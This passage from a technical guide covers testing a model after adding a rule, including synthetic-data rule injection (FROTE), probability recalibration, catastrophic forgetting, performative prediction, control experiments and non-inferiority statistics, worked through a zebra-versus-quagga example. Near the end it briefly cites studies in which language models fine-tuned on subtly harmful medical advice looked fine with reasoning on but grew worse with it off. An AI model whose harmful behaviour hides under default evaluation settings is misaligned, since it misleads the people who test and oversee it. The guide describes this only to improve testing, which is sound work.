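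Some effects may have little to do with groups. *CogBias* (2026) found a direction in the activations for each of four families of cognitive bias, and used each direction to steer the model on all four. Steering lowered the bias score by 0.14 on the family the direction was found for and by 0.13 on the others. If a direction found for one bias works almost as well on another, steering with it probably disturbs the model generally.

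The evidence for broad shifts in behaviour is more direct than the evidence for shared features. A shift in caution probably explains much of the result for physical appearance, and general damage probably explains much of the StereoSet result, though both likely have a mixture of causes. A tester could separate these causes on BBQ by recording how often the model declines to choose and how often it picks the stereotyped person when it does choose. A change in caution alone would affect only the first rate. If the second rate changed mainly for groups with similar internal features, that would suggest shared features.

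### Choosing the groups in advance

A user has to decide which groups to test before seeing the results. As Kearns and colleagues point out, anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group of people it misclassified. Testing many groups also produces some apparent harm by chance. The list could include:

- every combination of the attributes in the rule, down to a minimum group size set beforehand
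- the other recorded attributes, especially any that are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the named one
- groups whose activations in the original model are closest to those of the named group, in case shared features cause spillover
- groups whose correct outputs differ most from those of the named group, in case the whole model shifts
- groups that would be badly harmed by a mistake, even if no theory predicts one

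The plan should also state how to divide the results, for instance into ambiguous and clear questions. The benchmark needs enough questions for each group, and 78 will often be too few.

Ten two-valued attributes give 1,024 combinations, so with many attributes there are too many subgroups to list. Kearns and colleagues instead train a second model, with only the protected attributes as input, to find subgroups whose rates differ from the overall rate. No known method is guaranteed to find the worst subgroup quickly in every case, but ordinary learning methods often work in practice. A user could fix the search procedure in advance, run it on half of the test data, and use the other half to check whether the groups it finds are worse off.

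## How adding a rule shifts the training distribution

A model learns from a particular mix of inputs and labels, its training distribution. Imposing a rule can change that mix, and the model may then get worse at cases the rule doesn't cover or predict the wrong probabilities. This can happen in several ways:

- The user edits or adds training data, for instance by relabelling old cases or generating new ones that obey the rule.
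- The user trains the model further on the rule's cases alone, so the rest of the original data no longer influences it.
- The corrected model makes decisions about people, and their responses change the data from which the next model learns.

### Generating cases that obey a rule

Suppose a lender lowers its minimum age for a loan from 30 to 26. Its records show refusals for applicants between those ages, so a model trained on those records will keep refusing them. *FROTE* (Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) adds synthetic applicants who meet the rule's condition to the training data and labels them as the rule requires. The method changes only the data, so it works with any algorithm that trains a classifier on tabular data.

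FROTE aims to minimise a loss with two parts. For a single rule, the loss is:

P(covered) × (average loss against the rule's label on covered cases) + P(not covered) × (average loss against the original label on all other cases)

If a rule covers 10% of cases, and the model disobeys it on 20% of those and misclassifies 5% of the rest, the loss is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.065. The method works as follows:

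1. If the user allows it, relabel covered training cases to match the rule, or drop those that conflict with it.
2. Select some covered cases, and for each one pick one of its five nearest covered neighbours.
3. Create a new case from each pair. Its numerical values lie at a random point between the two, and its categories are the most common ones among the neighbours. Adjust any value that would break the rule's condition.
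4. Label the new cases as the rule requires, add them to the data and retrain the model.
5. Keep the batch if the loss falls, and discard it otherwise. Repeat from step 2 until reaching a limit on rounds or on added cases.

FROTE adapts the third step from SMOTE, a standard way of adding examples of a rare class. If a rule covers fewer than six training cases, FROTE drops some of the rule's conditions to find base cases. For a rule about single people under 29 who earn over $150,000, it might use cases of single people under 29 with any income. The new cases must still meet every condition in the original rule.

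Alkan and colleagues tested this on eight public datasets of 569 to 45,222 cases, using three training algorithms. They extracted rules that described each original model, then altered them by reversing a comparison, changing a value and adding a condition from another rule. This gave 100 rules per dataset, each covering 5% to 25% of the cases. They also varied the share of covered cases that went into the training data from 40% down to none, in which case the model had never seen the situation the rule concerns.

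On held-out cases, adding synthetic data generally improved the combined score more than relabelling alone. The gain was larger when the training data had few or no covered cases, since there was little to relabel. These are averages for two of the datasets:

| Dataset and algorithm | Cases added, relative to the data | Change in agreement with the rules | Change in F1 outside coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
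| Wine, logistic regression | 13.6% | +0.354 | −0.023 |
| Wine, random forest | 0.4% | +0.020 | 0.000 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 35.6% | +0.075 | −0.003 |
| Adult, random forest | 0.5% | +0.012 | 0.000 |

Logistic regression needed far more added data, and its performance outside coverage fell slightly. We would expect this from a model that separates the classes with a single flat boundary, because moving the boundary for covered cases also moves it for others. A random forest can change its predictions in one region without changing them elsewhere.

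### Why Overlay lost so much accuracy

Alkan and colleagues compared FROTE with Overlay, an earlier method that Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2022) describe in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*. Overlay adjusts individual predictions and leaves the model and its training data unchanged. It stores both a rule that describes the model's behaviour and the user's edited version of that rule. Suppose the user raises a minimum age from 26 to 30. With soft constraints, Overlay changes a 28-year-old applicant's age to 25 and returns the model's prediction for the altered applicant. With hard constraints, it returns the answer that the edited rule implies, whatever the model predicts.

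The table gives average changes for logistic regression. The overall score weights the other two by coverage.

| Dataset | Method | Agreement with the rules | F1 outside coverage | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | Overlay, soft | +0.008 | −0.012 | −0.008 |
| Breast Cancer | Overlay, hard | +0.021 | −0.313 | −0.237 |
| Breast Cancer | FROTE | +0.080 | −0.014 | +0.030 |
| Mushroom | Overlay, soft | +0.046 | −0.001 | +0.001 |
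| Mushroom | Overlay, hard | +0.202 | −0.168 | −0.158 |
| Mushroom | FROTE | +0.049 | 0.000 | +0.014 |

Alkan and colleagues conclude that FROTE did significantly better on every dataset, but their appendix shows that soft constraints raised the overall score of a random forest on Adult by 0.114, compared with 0.036 for FROTE. On Mushroom, hard constraints also improved agreement with the rules about four times as much as FROTE did.

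The losses under hard constraints occurred outside the rules' coverage. This may be because Overlay assigns the opposite label to any case that satisfies the old rule but not the edited one. That makes sense for the 28-year-old, who qualified under the old age limit and no longer does, but Alkan and colleagues changed their rules much more drastically. Suppose the old rule approves incomes above $50,000, which covers 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 540 of those approvals are right. The new rule reverses the comparison and approves incomes of $50,000 or less. All 600 applicants now satisfy only the old rule, so Overlay rejects them all under hard constraints. FROTE's objective counts them as outside the new rule's coverage and scores them against their original labels, so errors among them rise from 60 to 540.

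Daly and colleagues recommend Overlay for small adjustments, such as a new age threshold, so this comparison tests it outside its intended use. In their experiments, hard constraints did better than soft ones on tic-tac-toe, where exact rules determine the outcome.

### When added cases cost more than they gain

Adding cases changes the mix of training data. If a rule covers 100 of 1,000 training cases and the user adds 500 synthetic cases that it also covers, its share rises from 10% to 40% (600 of 1,500). This is about the largest increase possible under the usual quota in these experiments. The mix of labels and groups changes too, and rebalancing one attribute can unbalance another, as happened with Fair-SMOTE.

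Alkan and colleagues report that beyond a certain point, adding more cases generally harms overall performance more than it improves agreement with the rules. They attribute this to excessive overlap between classes and too many examples of one class inside another's region. This point depends on the model and dataset, and they give no figures for it.

FROTE's test for keeping a batch could easily accept one that lowers overall performance. It gives equal weight to agreement with the rules and F1 on cases the rules don't cover, because the share of future cases they will cover is unknown. It would therefore keep a batch that raises agreement by 3 points and lowers F1 by 2. If the rules cover 10% of real cases, the overall effect is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 2, a loss of 1.5 points.

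The test also scores each batch on the enlarged data, which includes the synthetic cases from earlier batches but not the new one. If the rule covers 100 real cases and 500 synthetic ones, a model that obeys it on every synthetic case but only 40 real ones agrees with the rule on 90% of all covered cases (540/600), but on only 40% of the real ones. The model has also trained on the cases FROTE uses to score it outside the rule's coverage, so memorising them could hide a drop in performance.

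The gains that Alkan and colleagues report don't have this problem, since they were measured on held-out cases. A user deciding how many cases to add should likewise use a separate sample of real cases in their natural proportions.

### How reweighting distorts probabilities

Adding cases of one class, or giving them more weight in training, also changes the probabilities a model predicts. Suppose 10% of a lender's customers defaulted, and the lender counts each default nine times so that defaults make up half of the training data. Among 100 similar customers, the 10 who defaulted now count as 90, the same as the 90 who repaid. A model that fits the reweighted data will predict a risk of 0.50 for customers whose true risk is 0.10.

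In general, reweighting multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by a constant. If π is the true share of positives and π′ is their share after reweighting, the constant is

[π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

In the example it is 9, so a true risk of 0.02 becomes 0.16 and a true risk of 0.30 becomes 0.79. Dividing the odds by the same constant recovers the true probability p from the predicted probability q:

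p = q(π/π′) / [q(π/π′) + (1 − q)(1 − π)/(1 − π′)]

For q = 0.50, this gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.10. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) traces the formula to Bayes' rule and states its main assumption, that the features of cases within each class stay the same. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) describes an equivalent adjustment for decision trees.

Medical data fit the formula well. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) predicted ovarian cancer in patients, about 20% of whom had malignant tumours. Models trained on balanced data overestimated the odds of cancer by a factor of roughly 3.7 to 4.5, where the formula predicts 4.2. Balancing did not make the models better at ranking patients by risk. It helped them detect more cancers at the usual threshold of 0.5, but lowering the threshold to 0.19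 without balancing had a similar effect.

However, the formula does not suit FROTE. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that it can correct for discarding cases from the common class, but not for SMOTE, which also changes what the cases in a class look like. FROTE builds on SMOTE and adds cases only where a rule applies, so dividing every prediction's odds by the same constant would be wrong.

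A better remedy is to adjust the predictions to match the outcomes in a held-out sample. In Liu's experiments with SMOTE, this reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.061 to 0.021, compared with 0.052 for models trained on the unaltered data. If the rule reflects a new policy, the held-out labels must follow that policy, because adjusting to the old labels would partly undo the correction.

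### Which labels to test against

Old labels are the wrong measure of a new policy on the cases the rule covers. Suppose the lower age limit affects 100 of 1,000 test applicants, and the old records show approvals for only 20 of them. The original model matched 90% of the old labels both inside and outside the rule's coverage. After the correction, the model approves all 100 affected applicants and treats everyone else as before. It now matches 20 old labels inside coverage and 810 outside, so its measured accuracy falls from 90% to 83% even though it does what the lender wants.

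FROTE's evaluation avoids this by scoring the model's predictions on covered cases against the rule's own label. But any model that obeys the rule then gets a perfect score on those cases, even if the rule is wrong. When a user wants to correct a factual mistake rather than apply a policy, people who have not seen the rule should label a sample of the covered cases.

Alkan and colleagues also tested wrong rules by keeping the test cases' original labels. FROTE lets a user express doubt about a rule by applying its label to synthetic cases only some of the time. On the Mushroom dataset, accuracy on covered cases rose by 0.249 when the synthetic labels followed the rule 80% of the time and by 0.173 when they always did. Expressing doubt also helped on Wine but made almost no difference on Breast Cancer, and results varied widely between runs.

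The original labels are still the right standard for cases the rule doesn't cover, but the user needs a sample of real cases that nobody has relabelled, resampled or used for training. Suppose the corrected model is right on 95% of the cases the rule covers and 80% of the others. It scores 86% on test data with the altered mix, where the rule covers 40% of cases, but 81.5% on the original mix, where the rule covers 10%. The score on the altered mix therefore hides much of the model's weakness on cases the rule doesn't cover.

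### Forgetting after training on rule cases alone

A model trained further on new cases alone can get worse at what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The quagga network may have faced this risk, since it was retrained to satisfy the rules more fully.

Some apparent forgetting is only a change in the scale of the scores. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, trained image classifiers further on half of their classes, using sketches, paintings and cartoons. Accuracy on the other half fell from 23.8% to 3.5%. The networks could still tell those classes apart, but their scores had fallen below those of the classes in the new data. Adding a single constant to the missing classes' scores raised accuracy on them to 30.5% or 54.0%, depending on how the researchers estimated the constant. The larger constant also lowered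 accuracy on the retrained classes, from 81.3% to 60.1%. If retraining had the same effect on "zebra", the network might still give ordinary zebras higher zebra scores than it gives horses, but the scores would be too low for it to classify them as zebras.

Correcting one answer can also change an unrelated one. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) corrected a language model's answer to a question about public relations. The model then stopped recognising "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" as duplicates. The correction had sharply lowered the scores of "duplicates" and "not", which didn't affect the public relations question because neither word was a likely answer. Part of the change carried over to the question about duplicates, where the two scores were nearly equal. "Duplicates" fell from −2.23 to −2.63 and "not" from −2.30 to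 −2.56, so "not" now scored higher.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on fixed answers, with reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own answers and gets a reward for correct ones. Both methods did similarly well on the new task, but reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting of earlier abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. This measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models.

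In the image experiment, any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit. Training on arbitrary correct labels caused more forgetting than training on the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs. The zebra rule also allows more than one answer, because it excludes "zebra" without specifying another class. Training the network towards its second choice would therefore probably cause less forgetting than training it towards an arbitrary class.

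In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training in language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They attribute this to the model learning from its own current answers. Supervised training caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

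A more direct remedy is to include old data in the further training. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, almost eliminated forgetting by penalising changes in a model's outputs on earlier text. Text generated by the model itself worked as well as real training data, which helps users who don't have the original data. The remedy worked less well for small models that had little capacity left after training on a lot of text. When the further training is meant to correct a rule, the old data should exclude cases the rule covers, because the outputs on those cases are meant to change.

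The damage may be hard to repair after training. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) found that forgetting in language models was concentrated in the output weights for tokens (words or parts of words) that rarely occur in the new data. This resembles the falling scores of missing classes in Mai and colleagues' experiment. A small change to the training procedure prevented 39 to 68% of the forgetting in seven settings, but editing the affected weights after training recovered less than 5%. Mai and colleagues' adjustment after training worked much better, so a simple repair may work for some models but not others.

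In practice, forgetting is often milder. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 30 combinations of model and training method that reflect common practice, and mostly found low to moderate forgetting. It counted the questions a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, because averages can hide these losses.

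They also subtract losses that lucky guesses would explain. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, they estimate that the model first guessed 0.2 / 3, or about 6.7%, of all the questions correctly. It would get about 30% of those wrong the second time, so chance explains roughly 2 points of the loss. These results may be too reassuring for someone correcting a single rule, because common training methods often use much larger and more varied data.

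### When the corrected model changes later data

Using the corrected model can also change the data it later receives. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender that charges higher interest to people its model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default.

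*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with weights θ. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on that data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how retraining on the new data produces another model, whose deployment changes the data again.

Suppose a group's default rate is 5% plus half the risk the model predicts. If a user's rule sets the predicted risk at 30%, then 20% of the group default. A model retrained on those records predicts 20%, and then 15% default. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both approach 10%.

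*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls a model performatively stable if it appears optimal on the data that its own use produces, as the model that predicts 10% does. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, and may be a different model. In this example, a model that predicted no risk would reduce the default rate to 5% and the average squared error from 0.09 to 0.05.

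Later records are therefore weak evidence that a rule was right. A user who sees a 20% default rate might conclude that the group was always risky, although the rule caused most of those defaults. If the lender refuses the group altogether, it gets no repayment records for them. Giving a small random sample of the affected applicants ordinary terms would show how they behave without the rule.

### Checking for a shift

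A user can test whether the inputs have changed by training a classifier to tell old data from new. The user takes equal numbers of old and new cases, trains the classifier on half of them and tests it on the rest. Accuracy close to 50% means the classifier found no difference. If accuracy is clearly higher, the features the classifier relies on can help show what changed.

The result can be misleading when the new data contain most of the old data. After FROTE adds 500 cases to 1,000, only a third of the new dataset is synthetic. Even a classifier that identified every synthetic case would be right only about 67% of the time, because it could not determine which dataset the remaining cases came from. Comparing the synthetic cases with the real covered ones is more informative. If the classifier can easily separate them, the corrected model may have learned to follow the rule on cases that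 do not resemble real applicants.

A classifier that receives only the inputs cannot detect relabelling, so it helps to also compare the share of covered cases, the share of each label among covered and uncovered cases, and the share of each group, taking any training weights into account. For data collected after deployment, a recession or a new advertising campaign could also explain a difference. Applicants from the same period whom the rule did not affect can help separate the rule's effect from these other causes.

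A large shift is not necessarily harmful, since FROTE changes the data on purpose. The untouched sample shows whether performance fell outside the rule's coverage, and a retraining control can show whether the rule caused the fall.

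## Designing a before-and-after test

Comparing a corrected network with the original shows how its behaviour changed, but the change could come from the rule, from the extra training or from chance. To separate these causes for the zebra rule, a user needs four versions of the network:

- The original, saved before any retraining.
- The corrected network, trained further on labelled ImageNet pictures and on the zebra rule.
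- The retraining control, trained further on the same labelled pictures, in the same order and for the same number of steps, but without the rule.
- The irrelevant-rule control, trained like the corrected network but with a rule of the same form about something else.

All three retrained copies need to be trained on the labelled pictures. If the rule were the whole training objective, the retraining control would have nothing to train on and would be the same as the original.

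The irrelevant rule could be that trucks with ladders which are not red are not fire engines:

∀x: truck(x) ∧ ladder(x) ∧ ¬red(x) → ¬fire engine(x)

This rule has the same structure as the zebra rule, and "fire engine" is also an ImageNet class. The user would apply it to as many pictures of yellow fire engines as there are quagga pictures in the retraining. Before retraining, the network should also satisfy it about as poorly as the zebra rule, because a rule that the network already obeys hardly changes the weights.

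The comparisons isolate different effects:

- Corrected network against original: the total change, which matters most to people who will use the network.
- Retraining control against original: the effect of the extra training.
- Corrected network against retraining control: the effect of adding the zebra rule.
- Irrelevant-rule control against retraining control: the effect of adding any rule of this form.
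- Corrected network against irrelevant-rule control: the effect of the zebra rule's content.

### What the controls can reveal

An irrelevant control can show that an apparent effect has a different cause. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, studied methods that improve language models by adding facts from a database to the text they read. One method, K-BERT, scored 94.0 at recognising medical terms, compared with a published score of 92.5 for the same kind of model without added facts. But it scored 93.9 with random facts and 93.8 with random noise, so the content of the facts explained almost none of the gain. They found much the same with other methods across 12 datasets.

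*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for correct answers raised its score on a mathematics benchmark by 29.1 points, and rewarding it at random raised the score by 21.4. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used newly generated calculations, which the model could not have seen, and found that only correct rewards gave steady gains. An irrelevant control, such as random rewards, can therefore also expose a problem with the test cases.

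Controls can confirm that the content of the training matters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) paired harmful training data with controls that had the same prompts, subject and format but different answers. The harmful data raised the measure of dangerous content by 0.175, while the controls lowered it by 0.016.

Many tests of side effects lack such controls. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 32 language models that developers had protected against one risk, such as leaking private data, and measured what happened to other risks. They found a statistically significant change in 77.1% of 166 tests. For four selected cases where another risk had increased, they also trained control models on harmless data with the same amount of updating, and the controls did not show the increase. This is good evidence that extra training alone did not cause the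 increase in those four cases. In the others, it may have caused some of the change.

### Several random seeds

Training is partly random, for instance in the order in which the network sees the pictures. A random seed fixes these choices, so the user should train one copy of each retrained network per seed and compare copies that share a seed.

Suppose the user tries five seeds, and the corrected network's accuracy on ordinary zebras differs from the retraining control's by −1, −3, −2, −4 and 0 points. The average difference is −2 points, with a standard error of 0.71. With five seeds, the 95% interval extends 2.776 standard errors either side of the average, from about −4.0 to 0.0. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) uses the same multiplier. The average loss could therefore be anywhere from negligible to about twice the measured average.

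*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) is more cautious and reports its five repetitions without a significance test, because so few give little power to detect a difference. This seems right for small effects. Even with no real effect, all five differences would have the same sign 1 time in 16. Five seeds can still show that a correction works in three runs and fails in two, so every run should be reported as well as the average.

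Training several copies with different random seeds matters most for claims about the method or the rule. A user deploying one particular copy mainly needs to know how that copy behaves, and can test it on many pictures.

### Test sets for the zebra rule

The test sets include the kinds of case described earlier, such as near misses, as well as related groups and unrelated classes.

| Test set | Pictures | Expected result for the corrected network |
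|---|---|---|
| Unseen covered cases | Quaggas from museums that supplied no training pictures; zebras digitally recoloured brown | Rarely classed as zebras, with equid, stripe and colour scores as before |
| Near misses | Ordinary zebras, plain horses, tigers | Same classes as before |
| Logical consequences | The unseen covered cases, queried with other formulas | "Every striped equid is a zebra" is now nearly false of them; the zebra rule scores the same with "colourful" in place of "not black and white" |
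| Related groups: brown-striped foals | Foals of ordinary zebras | No longer classed as zebras if the network follows the rule, though the user presumably wants them to be |
| Related groups: okapis | Okapis in zoos and in the wild | Same outputs as before |
| Unrelated classes | ImageNet's validation pictures of teapots, dogs, cars and so on | Accuracy within a margin set beforehand, and no more changed answers than in the retraining control |

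The test with "colourful" comes from a footnote in *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, which points out that both wordings should have the same satisfaction because the two colour concepts exclude each other. If the scores differed, it would mean that the network does not treat the two concepts as opposites.

Both controls should behave much like the original on all these sets. The irrelevant-rule control should also stop classifying yellow fire engines as fire engines; otherwise, its rule had no effect and it is not a useful control.

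Recoloured zebra photographs are easy to produce in large numbers, but the network might respond to traces of the editing. To check this, the user can run other photographs through the same software and leave the zebras black and white. The network should still class those as zebras.

Test designers can easily forget near misses and consequences. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) criticises tests of edited language models for lacking negative examples, cases where the edited answer would be wrong. Adding tests with negated statements and fact-checking questions showed that even leading editing methods often relied on shortcuts.

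### Who chooses the pictures

If the person who wrote the rule also chooses the test pictures, the pictures will probably resemble the examples that person had in mind. Suppose the user has 40 quagga photographs from two museums and randomly sets aside half for testing. The test pictures are new to the network, but they may show the same animals in the same glass cases as the other half. Setting aside all the photographs from one museum would be a harder test.

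Someone other than the rule's author should collect at least part of the test set. That person could work from the user's purpose, "keep quaggas apart from zebras", without seeing the rule's wording, and decide whether "zebra" would be acceptable for each picture. Other people would separately label whether each picture shows an equid, stripes and a black-and-white coat. If the rule forbids "zebra" where the collector accepts it, as with a brown-striped foal, the rule is probably at fault.

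The same applies when early results influence the test. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran a pilot on seven traits and chose two that had clearly shifted. He then wrote new questions for those two and reported only the results from the new questions.

### From results to diagnoses

| Result | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction rises, condition scores fall, and quaggas keep high zebra scores | Vacuous satisfaction; refitted probes can show whether the network lost the concept or the old probe is out of date |
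| The quaggas used in training pass, but new ones fail | The network memorised particular pictures |
| Quaggas in museums pass, but recoloured zebras fail | The network may have learned to recognise museum displays |
| Quaggas pass, but ordinary zebras fail in the corrected network only | The network ignores the part of the rule about colour |
| Zebra scores for quaggas fall equally in all three retrained networks | The extra training lowered them, not the rule |
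| All three retrained networks lose similar accuracy on unrelated classes | The extra training caused forgetting |
| The corrected network and the irrelevant-rule control lose accuracy, but the retraining control does not | Training on any rule of this form does damage, perhaps because the rule has too much weight in the loss |
| Only the corrected network loses accuracy | The content of the zebra rule caused the loss |
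| Everything passes except brown-striped foals | The network follows the rule, but the rule is wrong |
| Some seeds pass and others fail | The rule and training data do not determine the outcome |

These diagnoses are starting points, and several can apply at once. For example, if new quaggas fail, the user should also check whether the new training data differ from the old.

### When no case breaks the rule

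If the corrected network classifies none of 300 independent covered pictures as a zebra, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a network with that rate would pass all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After n passes and no failures, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

With 8 failures in 300, the upper bound on the failure rate is just under 5%, and with 9 it is just over. A user who can accept a 5% failure rate could therefore decide before the test to allow up to 8 failures.

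The cases have to be independent, which is hard to achieve with quaggas. Museums hold only about two dozen mounted quaggas, so 300 photographs of them are not 300 independent cases. If the network gets every photograph of all 24 animals right, the upper bound on the share of such animals it would get wrong is still about 12%. More photographs of the same animals barely help. When cases come in related groups, Nam (2011) describes the effect of group size on a test's power as secondary. Kaplan handles the same problem by counting a question and its six paraphrases as one independent unit.

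Recoloured photographs of 300 different zebras would give a bound of about 1%, but only for recoloured zebras. The user should report the two results separately.

### Counting only the cases that changed

To find out whether accuracy fell, the user should give both networks the same pictures and compare their answers one by one. Suppose the user tests 1,000 pictures of horses:

| | Corrected network right | Corrected network wrong |
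|---|---|---|
| Original right | 860 | 40 |
| Original wrong | 20 | 80 |

Accuracy fell from 90% to 88%. McNemar's test leaves out the 940 pictures on which both networks were right or both were wrong. The other 60 were 40 losses, which only the original network got right, and 20 gains, which only the retrained network got right. If retraining had made the network neither better nor worse, each of the 60 would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The chance of 40 or more losses would then be about 0.7%, so the fall is probably real. A test that treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of pictures would put the chance of a fall this large at about 8%.

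Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend this test for updated language models. They ran compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions. One version changed the correctness of 9.0% of answers and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, a clearly significant drop. Another changed the correctness of 8.7% of answers, but its gains and losses cancelled out.

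For the zebra rule, the second outcome would still count as a side effect, so the user should report the share of changed answers as well as the change in accuracy.

Some answers change even when the model hasn't been updated. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same Llama model, sometimes with different software or hardware, 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers switched between right and wrong because of tiny rounding differences. A user can measure this effect by running the original network twice, and can then compare the changes in the corrected network with those in the retraining control.

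### Showing that a loss is small

A test that finds no significant harm may have been too small. As *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) puts it, "Failure to detect a difference is not equivalence." Suppose the user tests 100 horses, and four answers become wrong while two become right. The loss of 2 points is not significant under McNemar's test, because four or more losses out of six would occur by chance 34% of the time. But the upper 95% bound on the loss is about 6 points, so the true loss could plausibly be that large.

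A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The user chooses a margin, the largest loss that would be acceptable, and the network passes only if the upper bound on its loss is below that margin. For a margin of 2 points, the number of pictures follows from these steps:

1. Suppose 6% of answers change and the true loss is zero. The standard error of the measured loss is then √(0.06/n), where n is the number of pictures.
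2. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the network passes if the measured loss plus 1.645 standard errors is below 0.02.
3. By chance, the measured loss will vary around zero. It will be below 0.842 standard errors 80% of the time.
4. For an 80% chance of passing, 0.02 must therefore equal 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors.

Solving for n gives:

n = 0.06 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.02² ≈ 928

The user therefore needs about 930 pictures for each group, and the number is sensitive to the assumptions:

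| Assumption changed | Pictures per group |
|---|---|
| None | about 930 |
| Stricter level of 2.5% instead of 5% | about 1,180 |
| 12% of answers change instead of 6% | about 1,860 |
| The true loss is 1 point instead of zero | about 3,700 |

*Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a more careful test, also by Nam, as the standard for planning such studies. This test estimates the standard error as if the loss were exactly at the margin. Under the original assumptions, this raises the required sample size from about 930 to about 980.

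ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures of each class. Fifty zebra pictures are enough to rule out a loss of about 9 points, but nothing smaller, so a serious test of ordinary zebras needs new photographs. The nearly 50,000 pictures of unrelated classes, taken together, are enough to rule out a loss of about 0.3 points.

### Testing many groups

Searching many groups for harm produces false alarms. If a user tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level and none has become worse off, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction is to test each group at 5%/20, or 0.25%. Holm's method, which is less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next smallest with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

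Claiming that all 20 groups are non-inferior, when each has passed its own test, needs no correction for multiple testing. Suppose the claim is false because the loss for foals is really at or above the margin. The user will make the claim only if foals pass by mistake, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Testing the other 19 groups cannot raise this chance, because they have to pass as well.

Requiring all 20 groups to pass lowers the test's power. If each group has an 80% chance of passing when its true loss is zero, the chance that all 20 pass is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Raising that to 80% requires a 98.9% chance for each group, which takes about 2,300 pictures per group instead of 930. If only some groups pass and the user wants to list them as safe, the test again needs a correction for multiple comparisons, because each group on the list is another chance to be wrong.

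Kübler and colleagues also compare ways of searching for harm. Pooling all the changed cases works best when harm affects many groups. When it affects only one, it is better to take the group with the strongest evidence of a fall and check whether chance alone would produce a result that extreme, given the number of groups tested. Pooling can hide changes, as in Kaplan's pilot, where the overall score for seven traits did not move although two of them had clearly shifted.

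### Setting thresholds in advance

Before looking at any results, the user should write down the test sets, the margin for each group, the number of failures allowed and the comparison that will decide whether to deploy the network. The plan also has to define a failure. Suppose a quagga gets a zebra score of 0.3 and "zebra" is still the network's top class. The network passes if a failure means a score above 0.5, but fails if it means that "zebra" ranks first. Such choices can change the result. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) found that multiple-choice questions seemed to favour one editing method over others.

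A margin chosen after seeing the data is less convincing. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compares compressed models on 542 programming tasks with a margin of 3 points, and states that the margin was chosen this way. After correction for multiple tests, two comparisons had a p-value of 0.051, so a slightly wider margin would have made them pass.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, which depends on what the network is for. *ETA* (2026) bases its margin on the largest difference between runs that should have behaved identically. This stops researchers from choosing a margin to suit the result, but it gives a noisier set-up a larger margin. It would be better to set the margin by how much harm a loss would do, and to use repeated runs to check whether the test is precise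 enough.

For a language model, the plan should also list the settings to test. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. When the models reasoned before answering, those trained on up to three quarters harmful advice gave answers that looked no worse than those of a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, behaviour grew steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. A test run only in the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed this.

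### What a small team can leave out

A small team that plans to deploy one copy can begin with the original and corrected networks and a single seed. The controls mainly help explain why a result occurred. If the corrected network passes every test, the team can use it without knowing how much of the improvement came from the rule. If it fails on ordinary zebras, the team can next train the retraining control to find out whether to change the rule or the training. The irrelevant-rule control can wait until the retraining control has ruled out the extra training as the cause.

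The team can also test fewer groups. For the zebra rule, ordinary zebras probably matter most, followed by foals and horses. The team should keep human labels for the covered pictures, because the network's own concept scores may have changed. Testing unrelated classes takes almost no work, since the validation pictures already have labels.

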